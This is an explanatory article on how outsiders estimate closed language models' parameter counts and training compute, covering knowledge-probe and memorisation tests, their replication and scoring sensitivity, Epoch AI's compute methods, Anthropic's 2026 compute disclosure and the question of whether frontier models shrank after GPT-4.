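Price and speed are imperfect guides to a closed model's size because they also depend on the provider's chips, traffic and profit margin. Another way to estimate size is to quiz the model on obscure facts, such as the founding year of a small town in Maine. A model can't deduce such facts the way it can work out an arithmetic problem it has never seen. If it answers reliably without searching the web, its parameters must store the answers, and a given number of parameters can store only a limited number of facts.

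### Bits per parameter

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Morris and colleagues later found about 3.6 bits, so estimates usually assume 2 to 4. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, a summary of one such experiment, describes comparing each model with a stronger reference model to separate text it had memorised from text that any good model could predict. The maximum amount a model could memorise rose in proportion to its parameter count, whatever the training data.

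In principle, dividing the number of bits a model has stored by the number of bits one parameter can hold gives a lower bound on the model's size. For a sparse model, the bound applies to the total parameter count, because every expert can hold facts, including those that a given token doesn't use.

The bound is far too weak to use directly. A founding year within the last 500 years or so takes about 9 bits to store, so a model could memorise the answers to 1,400 such questions with about 6,300 parameters. Nobody can test a model on every fact it has memorised, so a practical estimate has to compare its score with those of models of known size on the same questions.

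### A test with 1,400 questions

Bojie Li, chief scientist at the startup Pine AI, made this comparison in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first published in April 2026. The paper uses seven tiers of 200 questions each, defined by six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark answers it correctly and the next smaller one doesn't.

| Tier | Landmark | Example question |
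|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
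| 7 | None of the six | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

About 40% of the questions come from Wikidata, a public database. Another quarter ask for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work or connections.

In the first version, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half a point for some partly right answers. Li averaged the seven tiers and fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models, which had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

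accuracy = 0.147 × log₁₀(billions of parameters) + 0.132

Each tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 points. Li's explanation for this logarithmic relationship is that a few facts appear all over the web and most appear hardly anywhere, so a model has to be many times larger to recall slightly more of the rare ones.

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%. Subtracting 0.132 from 0.719 leaves 0.587, and dividing that by 0.147 gives 3.99. Ten to the power of 3.99 is about 9,800, so the line gives an estimate of 9,800 billion parameters, or 9.8 trillion. Li's figure, calculated without rounding, was 9.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

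Because the line is so shallow, a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated size. A three-point change in the score changes the estimate by a factor of 1.6, and a model gains three points if just 21 of its 1,400 answers change from wrong to right.

The method was reasonably accurate on models of known size. Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the others and used it to estimate the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.6, and 88% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the true size.

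### The replication and the revised estimate

In May 2026, two outside researchers reran Li's code and found two problems that changed the large estimates a great deal.

First, the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Suppose a small model gets 10 of the 200 questions in tier 6 right and guesses wrongly on the rest. Its tier score is −0.90, and raising it to zero adds almost 13 points to its average over the seven tiers. Small models guess wrongly more often than large ones, so this raised their scores more and made the line flatter. On a flatter line, the same lead over small models corresponds to many more parameters.

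The researchers also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. In about a quarter of the questions on computer scientists, more than one researcher had that name. Another question asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer surveys have changed the answer.

Without the floors and the flagged questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The researchers took this drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices. They didn't present the new figure as correct, and their version fitted the open models less well than the original. R², the share of the variation in scores that the line explains, fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

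Li agreed. In a public reply, Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, that the work was premature, and that the estimates should have been ranges. Li also recalculated the sizes under other scoring rules, including these:

| Wrong answers | Floor at zero | Models used for the line | R² | GPT-5.5 (trillions) | Claude Opus 4.7 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
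| −1 | Yes | All open models | 0.92 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| −1 | No | All open models | 0.78 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0 | No effect | All open models | 0.91 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| −1 | No | Sparse only | 0.80 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 0 | No effect | Sparse only | 0.67 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

The size estimates change with the rule used, and so does the comparison between the two models. GPT-5.5 is estimated to be as large as Claude Opus 4.7 under one rule and five times as large under another.

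The revised paper removes the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor has nothing to change. Li also repaired or replaced flawed questions and fitted the line to 93 models:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(billions of parameters) + 0.242

GPT-5.5 now scores 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li chose this rule because it has no settings to adjust, even though others fit the open models slightly better. With a penalty of a quarter of a point and no floor, R² rises from 0.91 to 0.93 and the estimate for GPT-5.5 falls to 3.0 trillion, so we can't tell from the fit to open models which rule is right for closed ones. In the revision, Li puts more weight on ranges than in the original, and warns that even these are too narrow above about 1 trillion parameters.

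In June 2026, a month after the replication, Thompson's methods page still listed the first figure for GPT-5.5, 9.7 trillion parameters, as a useful cross-reference for his table of model sizes.

### Total size and release date

Two of the paper's broader findings survived the replication.

Recall follows total parameters more closely than active ones. Among 41 sparse models in the revised paper, Li found an R² of 0.67 for total size and 0.41 for active size. This is what we would expect if facts are spread over all the experts and the router selects the right ones for each question. But the contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because most of the sparse models in the first version had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R² by itself. The median errors in that version were also close, at a factor of 1.5 for total size and 1.7 for active size. In any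 case, a knowledge test can't supply the active parameter count needed to calculate training compute.

Li also found that recall at a given size hadn't improved over time across 96 open-weight models released between September 2023 and April 2026. At the same size, scores changed by −0.1 points a month, with a 95% range of −0.3 to +0.1. The replication got a similar result after controlling for developer and model family. Some researchers had estimated that the number of parameters needed for the same ability halves every three and a half months, which would have meant a gain of 1.2 points a month.

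Models of a given size have improved at other abilities, so ordinary exams are a poor way to estimate size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed parameter count. An outsider estimating size from that exam would mistake better training for more parameters.

### Finishing sentences from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) describes a different memory test. It uses 37 texts that nearly every developer's training data should contain, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, rather than obscure facts. The model is given between 4 and 24 words from a text and has to produce the next one. Larger models get more of these right.

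The test takes 100 passages from each text at each of six lengths, and tries five wordings of the request. It also includes four obscure texts as a baseline for how well the model predicts words it hasn't memorised. This produces 444 accuracy figures per model. Nikolić then uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the weighted average that best separates the models, to reduce them to one number, *z*. Fitting a curve to 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters gave:

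billions of parameters = 41.18 × e^(0.62*z*)

The fit had an R² of 0.95, and when Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the actual size. The evidence is weaker for the largest models than this suggests. Both 405-billion-parameter models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so leaving out one still keeps the other in the calibration.

A second method compares two models by averaging their accuracy gap on each text and checking whether the gaps favour one model more consistently than expected by chance. When this test indicated that one dense model was larger than another, it was correct about 91% of the time.

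For sparse and closed models, Nikolić gives only a lower bound, which is the higher of two figures: half the size estimated from the curve, and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats. The paper reports valid bounds for all 16 sparse models in the test, at 11 to 86% of their true size. The 86% figure is wrong because the paper lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 × 22 billion. Microsoft built that model on Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters, so the bound of 151 billion is too high. The other 15 bounds are valid, at 11 to 60% of the true size.

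The table compares these bounds with estimates from Li's revised line, calculated from the published scores without reasoning turned on.

| Model | Estimate from the revised line (billions) | Lower bound from famous texts (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,300 | 433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 405 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 | 111 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 | 111 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 340 | 12 |

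For most of these models, the estimate and the lower bound could both be right, since a model with 2,200 billion parameters has at least 111 billion. For the two smaller Claude models, the estimate is below the lower bound, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

Equal lower bounds don't show that models are the same size, so they don't support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion parameters, but so does Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion. A bound of 405 billion doesn't show how much larger a model might be either, because the pairwise test has no larger dense model to compare it with.

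### Refusals

A model that declines to answer looks smaller than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's revised test, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion parameters on the line. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which corresponds to only 49 billion. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. The famous-text test puts Sonnet 4 at 405 billion parameters or more, which also suggests that its low score comes mostly from refusals. A cautious model has less reason to decline to continue a sentence from *Moby Dick* than to decline a question about an obscure person, especially since Li's questions about researchers include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know.

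The same weights can give two very different size estimates. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, is estimated at 181 billion without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it. Without reasoning, it answered 34% of the tier 5 questions correctly and only 2% wrongly, so it must have declined to answer most of the rest. With reasoning, it got 84% right. Before estimating a closed model's size, it is therefore worth checking how often the model declines to answer and testing it both with and without reasoning.

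The line can make a model look too large, so the estimates for models that refuse a lot aren't necessarily lower bounds, although Li describes them that way. They would be if refusals were the only source of error. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but the line gives an estimate of 1.5 trillion, with a 90% range of about 0.5 to 4.9 trillion. If DeepSeek hadn't published the sizes, an outsider testing V4-Flash and V4-Pro with reasoning turned off would have concluded that Flash was eight times as large as Pro, when Pro is actually more than five times as large as Flash.

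### Training data and distillation

Overestimates like this are possible because models can store at most 2 to 4 bits per parameter and don't have to use all of that capacity for the kind of facts on the test. Training on more text containing such facts can raise a model's score without adding parameters. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 each have just under 360 billion parameters, but their scores with reasoning give estimates of 1.0 and 1.1 trillion.

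The choice of questions makes this worse. In the three hardest tiers, 43% of the questions are about computer scientists, so a model trained heavily on computer science papers has an advantage unrelated to its size. Fame on the web also matters. Li found that models recognised researchers behind widely used software much more often than others with similar numbers of citations. In future, developers could also deliberately leave obscure facts out of the training data and let their models look them up, which would make large models seem small.

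The available results show little sign that distillation makes small models look larger than they are, though in theory it could, by teaching them facts more efficiently. Google trained its Gemma 3 models by distillation, and the line gives estimates of 25 billion parameters for the 27-billion version and 10 billion for the 12-billion version. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B, which learned from the reasoning of the much larger R1, scored 57.2%, almost the same as the original's 56.8%. However, these are only a few models, and a developer could use distillation to transfer rare facts in particular.

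### Beyond the largest open model

The largest model behind Li's line has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 assumes that the line continues to about three times that size. Public statements about closed models allow a rough check:

| Model | Claimed size (trillions) | Source of the claim | Revised line (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 | Elon Musk | 2.0 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | Elon Musk | 2.0 |
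| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 | Elon Musk | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | Leak | 0.6 |

All four claims are within the line's 90% range, a factor of 3.2 either way. This mildly supports the method, and reading Musk's figures as total counts. The GPT-4 result is only just inside the range, and one or two refusals in every ten questions could account for the difference.

The line gives an estimate of 245 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is consistent with its estimated width of about 4,096 only if the model is very sparse.

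A better check would use larger models of known size. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion. Anyone with API access could give them the questions and see whether their scores fall on the line.

At that size, few of the questions still distinguish one model from another. GPT-5.5 gets at least 95% right in each of the first five tiers, so only tiers 6 and 7 leave much room for a larger model to score higher. Its lead over V4-Pro with reasoning is 5.3 points, equivalent to about 75 of the 1,400 questions, mostly in tiers 5 and 6. On the line, that lead implies that GPT-5.5 is a little over twice as large as V4-Pro. Tier 6 consists of questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer and Kimi K2.5 couldn't, so a high score there partly measures how much a model's training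 data resembled Google's.

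## Estimating a closed model's training compute

Training compute depends on the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, neither of which memory tests can measure. Outsiders instead estimate compute from guesses about these numbers, reports about chips and training time, or the model's benchmark scores. In December 2026, Anthropic gave them a rare chance to check their results and said that public estimates had typically been too high.

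### Three routes

**Parameters and tokens.** This method uses the usual formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, with guesses for both inputs. Many outsiders assume the developer balanced the two sensibly and guess the token count as a multiple of the active parameters. The compute estimate then grows with the square of the active parameter count, so a count that is twice too high quadruples the estimate. Epoch AI uses the formula in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP when it has a parameter count and a dataset size, as for ByteDance's Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

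The hardware method estimates training compute as chip-hours × peak FLOP/s × utilisation. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Chip-hours can also be estimated from training cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its point estimate, 3.4 × 10²⁵, is about the geometric mean of the two ends.

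**Benchmark scores.** When it has neither kind of input, Epoch AI infers compute from performance:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Read off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score.
4. Take the median over all the benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute was known, by hiding that figure and estimating it from each model's scores. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

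| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek-V2 is the only sparse model in the table and has the largest error. One case proves little, but the curves overestimate its compute, as expected. They give the compute that the reference models would have needed for the same score, and a sparse model can usually reach that score with less.

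Better training methods cause the same error. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro from scores because the model came out later than the others. It also leaves out reasoning models, whose scores depend heavily on reinforcement learning and on how long they run before answering.

Data Anthropic later published supports that last exclusion. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Converting those scores into pretraining compute would rank o3 above GPT-4.5, which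 is probably the wrong order.

### What the confidence labels allow

Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database by how certain they are. "Confident" means that the true value should be within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. A model's label reflects the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. Epoch AI's list of large models calls the first two levels "High-precision" and "Low-precision", and it doesn't always agree with the database documentation. For example, the documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, but the list labels it low-precision.

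Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, shows how little evidence an estimate can rest on. Epoch AI lists the model at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the figure speculative. It reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that Opus 4 is larger, and that it might be on the scale of GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. This gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the documentation's definition of "speculative" would allow anything from about 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is also seven times its estimate for GPT-4.5, which is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

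Epoch AI doesn't adjust for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

### Grok 4, step by step

Epoch AI describes xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its page on the resources used for Grok 4 also gives the chip-hours, so we can check whether the two figures are consistent. The first two steps below are Epoch AI's, and the last two apply the standard hardware formula.

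1. **Start from Grok 3.** Epoch AI puts it at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. **Scale up the chip-hours.** With an assumption about how much more training Grok 4 received, Epoch AI arrives at 246 million H100-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need a little over 100 days for that.
3. **Convert to operations.** At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, those hours could produce at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
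4. **Apply the utilisation.** The usual 30 to 50% gives 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The published figure of 5 × 10²⁶ is above that range. To reach it, the chips would have had to average 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is unusually high, or 29% of their 8-bit peak. xAI may have done much of the training at 8 bits, or the estimate of chip-hours may be too low. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, which Epoch AI says come largely from public statements that "are often vague".

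Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That ratio can't be converted to FLOP without a figure for Grok 3. If both models had the same pretraining, Epoch AI's estimates of their total compute leave only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the extra reinforcement learning, less than a tenth of Grok 4's total. If reinforcement learning instead took as many FLOP as pretraining, Grok 4's total would be around 9 × 10²⁶.

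The estimate changes again if xAI split its 246 million chip-hours equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while the model is writing answers during reinforcement learning. If utilisation was 40% in pretraining and a third of that in reinforcement learning, the total would be only 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI also calculated the cost of the run in two ways, from chip rental prices and from the depreciation and electricity costs of purchased chips. Both came to $490 million. Both calculations use the same chip-hours figure, so their agreement is not evidence that the figure is correct.

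### Anthropic's disclosure

The check came on December 4, 2026, from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who also led the 2020 study behind the 6-FLOP rule. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's pretraining losses in reply to a similar release from OpenAI. The post also gave a limit on compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. (California and New York use the same number as a threshold in their AI laws, and Anthropic wants a lower one.)

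Kaplan attributes recent gains more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it set no limits on its pace. Compute would still matter because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

A company's budget is a poor guide to the size of one training run. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. That quarter's spending would have paid for about 70 such runs.

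Anthropic left out most of what an outsider would need to correct a particular estimate. It gave no totals for individual models and didn't say which models were above the limit, which public estimates were too high, or by how much. Its accounting method is also mostly unknown. The LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The number format and the treatment of synthetic data, teacher models and earlier base models are still unknown.

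The statement covers models released in 2026, so it can't be used to check Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, and it isn't relevant to Grok 4. But it is evidence against assuming that a frontier model must have had a record training run.

### Nesov's revision

Vladimir Nesov, whose memory limits for closed models came up earlier, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4.x models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of initial training and had about 650 billion active parameters. The day after Kaplan's post, in a reply to backslashN, Nesov lowered the active count to about 450 billion and gave the new assumptions.

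Nesov's calculation runs the 6-FLOP rule backwards. If the developer trains on a fixed number of tokens per active parameter, then:

active parameters = √(training compute ÷ (6 × tokens per active parameter))

The table makes the changes one after another, each on top of the last.

| Assumption changed | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
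| None: 50,000 H100s at 8 bits | 3 × 10²⁶ | 120 | 650 |
| 16 bits instead of 8 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 120 | 460 |
| 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 120 | 320 |
| 60 tokens per parameter instead of 120 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 60 | 460 |

Nesov assumed 8-bit training partly because NVIDIA's coming Rubin chips run 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, compared with twice as fast on older chips. Assuming 16-bit training instead halves the estimated compute, but the estimate still exceeds Anthropic's limit.

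Fewer **tokens per parameter** can offset a cut in compute, because a model trained on less text per parameter can be larger for the same compute. Halving the ratio brings the active parameter count back to where it was two rows earlier, which is why a fourfold cut in compute lowered Nesov's size estimate by less than a third.

**Utilisation** here means the share of a chip's capacity that Anthropic uses when serving customers. It has no effect on training compute, but it matters to Nesov's estimate because the model sizes had to be consistent with Anthropic's prices and a believable profit margin. A smaller model should cost less to run, so to keep the same cost, Nesov had to assume lower utilisation. The next table gives the cost of the arithmetic for a million prompt tokens on H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at 8 bits.

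| Active parameters (billions) | Serving utilisation | Cost per million prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 65% | $0.56 |
| 325 | 30% | $0.61 |
| 450 | 40% | $0.63 |

The costs are nearly the same because cost depends on active parameters divided by utilisation. An outsider doesn't know either value. Differences of a few cents are too small to notice next to Opus 4.5's price of $5 per million input tokens.

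The price contains even less information about the training run. A model with 450 billion active parameters costs the same to serve whether Anthropic trained it on 9 trillion tokens, which would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or on 54 trillion, which would take 1.5 × 10²⁶.

Nesov's new figure is consistent with Anthropic's disclosure but not confirmed by it. Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its 2026 models, and Nesov is guessing that these include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 but not the larger Mythos and Fable models. Nesov also chose the cut to a quarter. Anthropic described the training compute of many of the models as "considerably less" than 10²⁶, which could mean 3 × 10²⁵. At 60 tokens per parameter, that would imply about 290 billion active parameters.

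It may be unclear which training to count toward a model. Nesov infers from the loss curves that Anthropic and OpenAI often continue pretraining an existing model instead of starting again. Two releases could then share most of their compute, and the later one's total would depend on whether it includes the shared part.

### How to state an estimate

1. **Say which training it includes.** Give the model version, and state whether the figure covers reinforcement learning, synthetic data, teacher models and any earlier base model. If reinforcement learning is in but its size is a guess, give it separately.
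2. **List the inputs**, and mark each as disclosed by the developer, reported by someone else, or guessed.
3. **Give the number format.** Don't compare an 8-bit total with a 16-bit one without saying so.
4. **Vary the inputs and publish the range.** If you guessed the tokens from the active count, change both together.
5. **Look for a second route that shares no inputs with the first.** Two calculations from the same chip-hours count as one.
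6. **Compare the range with anything the developer has disclosed**, and check that both cover the same stages of training.

For Opus 4.x, a statement on this pattern could read: pretraining took about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 4 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶. The inputs are 325 to 650 billion active parameters and 60 to 120 training tokens per active parameter, both guesses based on price and on how to train efficiently. The central figure assumes 16-bit training, and the total excludes reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If Anthropic's figure covers these models, it rules out everything above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the limit for pretraining is lower still because the figure includes reinforcement learning.

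## Did frontier models shrink after GPT-4?

In December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued that the best language models had become far smaller than GPT-4. Sizes had grown from 117 million parameters in OpenAI's GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and a leaked 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. At that pace, the largest models would have approached 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil instead estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

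### The evidence in 2024

Erdil started with the two best open-weight models at the time, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B. They were dense models with 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both scored better overall than the original GPT-4. So a developer could match GPT-4 with less than a tenth of its leaked total parameter count, though this doesn't establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic had done so.

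Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. The model was much cheaper and faster than earlier versions of GPT-4, and the calculation described earlier put it at about an eighth of GPT-4's size. That estimate could be off by a factor of 2, so the range is 100 to 400 billion parameters.

The estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less well supported. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. According to Erdil, a very well optimised provider might break even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that Anthropic charged well above cost. Erdil also noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down on long texts, but gave no range for its size.

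### Total and active size can move in opposite directions

Erdil compared total parameters. According to the leak, GPT-4 had only about 280 billion active parameters, so comparing active parameters gives a very different result. The table gives each model's size as a multiple of GPT-4's. The sizes of Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3 are known, while the three rows for GPT-4o use assumed sizes.

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Total ÷ GPT-4's | Active ÷ GPT-4's |
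|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 | 405 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, if dense | 200 | 200 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, if dense and at the top of Erdil's range | 400 | 400 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, if as sparse as GPT-4 | 200 | 31 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2,800 | 104 | 1.6 | 0.37 |

Llama 3.1 405B has less than a quarter of GPT-4's total parameters but does over 40% more arithmetic per token. Kimi K3 has more total parameters than GPT-4 but little more than a third as many active ones. Whether either model is larger or smaller than GPT-4 therefore depends on whether you compare total or active parameters.

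GPT-4o's active parameter count could be a ninth of GPT-4's, slightly lower or even higher. Erdil's method suggests the ninefold fall, because a scaled-down GPT-4 would presumably be as sparse as the original. A dense GPT-4o would also have to be smaller than 200 billion parameters to explain the same price and speed. By Epoch AI's rule for serving costs, GPT-4 costs about as much to run as a dense model with 950 billion parameters, so a dense GPT-4o would have about an eighth of that, or 120 billion.

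The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4.5* mentions rumours that GPT-4o has as few as 60 billion active parameters, which falls between the dense and sparse cases. It also gives GPT-4 about 200 billion active parameters instead of the leaked 280 billion. If the lower figure is right, a dense GPT-4o with 200 billion parameters would have about the same active size as GPT-4.

Training compute gives a rough check on the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI lists it at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice its figure for the earlier Claude 3 Opus. If Sonnet was dense with 400 billion parameters, that much compute would cover 15 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount. If it had the same total but was as sparse as GPT-4, it had about 62 billion active parameters and would have needed 96 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe for 2024. So Sonnet was either much less sparse than GPT-4 or larger than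 Erdil thought, unless the compute figure is too high, which is a real possibility because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores.

### What memory tests add

Scores on factual recall tests rise with total parameters, so they can be used to estimate size without relying on prices. In Li's revised test, GPT-4 answered 68.6% of questions correctly and GPT-4o 65.4%. A tenfold difference in size corresponds to 15.9 points, so a ninefold reduction should have lowered GPT-4o's score by about 15 points. The 3.2-point gap corresponds to only a 1.6-fold reduction.

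The uncertainty is large, though. Li's 90% range for a single model is a factor of 3.2 either way, so if the errors are independent, the range for the ratio between two models is about a factor of 5 either way. GPT-4o could then be anywhere from 8 times smaller than GPT-4 to 3 times larger. A ninefold fall is just outside that range, but a fall of 4.5 times, which the top of Erdil's range implies, is within it. Li's first version even estimated that GPT-4o was slightly larger than GPT-4, at 720 billion parameters against 666 billion, according to the table that Thompson (2026) reproduces.

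Nikolić's test with famous texts gives GPT-4o a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, which is compatible with nearly all of Erdil's range. Nikolić didn't test GPT-4, so the results can't show how much the size fell from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

I think the total parameter counts of frontier models more likely than not fell severalfold after GPT-4, but given the memory tests, "an order of magnitude" seems too confident.

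### Why companies might have chosen smaller models

Erdil gave several reasons for the change, and they don't all explain the same models equally well.

Before GPT-4, developers mainly tried to get the best model from a fixed training budget. Once millions of people were using the models, serving them became a large part of the cost. This made it worthwhile to train a smaller model on more text than would be best if training were the only cost. Erdil gives the example of Meta, which used more training compute for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 2 70B but kept the model the same size.

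Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, both companies had larger models than the ones they were selling.

Erdil also attributes the smaller models to training on more data per parameter, after the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter replaced the 2020 scaling laws. But according to the leaked figures, GPT-4 was already trained on about 46 tokens per active parameter, more than twice the Chinchilla figure. The best ratio is probably higher for sparse models than for dense ones, so developers may still have had reason to use more data. Even so, the Chinchilla rule seems a better explanation for why GPT-4 wasn't larger than for why its successors were smaller.

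**Longer reasoning.** A model that writes ten hidden tokens of reasoning for every token it shows the user has to be fast and cheap to run. But GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) dates the new training techniques behind reasoning models to around September 2024. OpenAI may have planned ahead, but this reason fits the models of 2025 better than it fits GPT-4o.

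Developers can spend extra compute on generating better synthetic training text instead of on a larger model, so training compute can grow while model size stays the same.

Demand and distillation seem the most convincing reasons for the smaller size of the models Erdil was writing about. OpenAI had also signalled a change as early as April 2023, when, according to The Decoder, Sam Altman compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end.

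### The first forecast: bigger than GPT-4

Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil thought these models would probably arrive in the first half of 2025.

| Model | Public information on total size | Li's estimate, with 90% range (trillions) | Larger than GPT-4? |
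|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's largest model at release | None | Yes |
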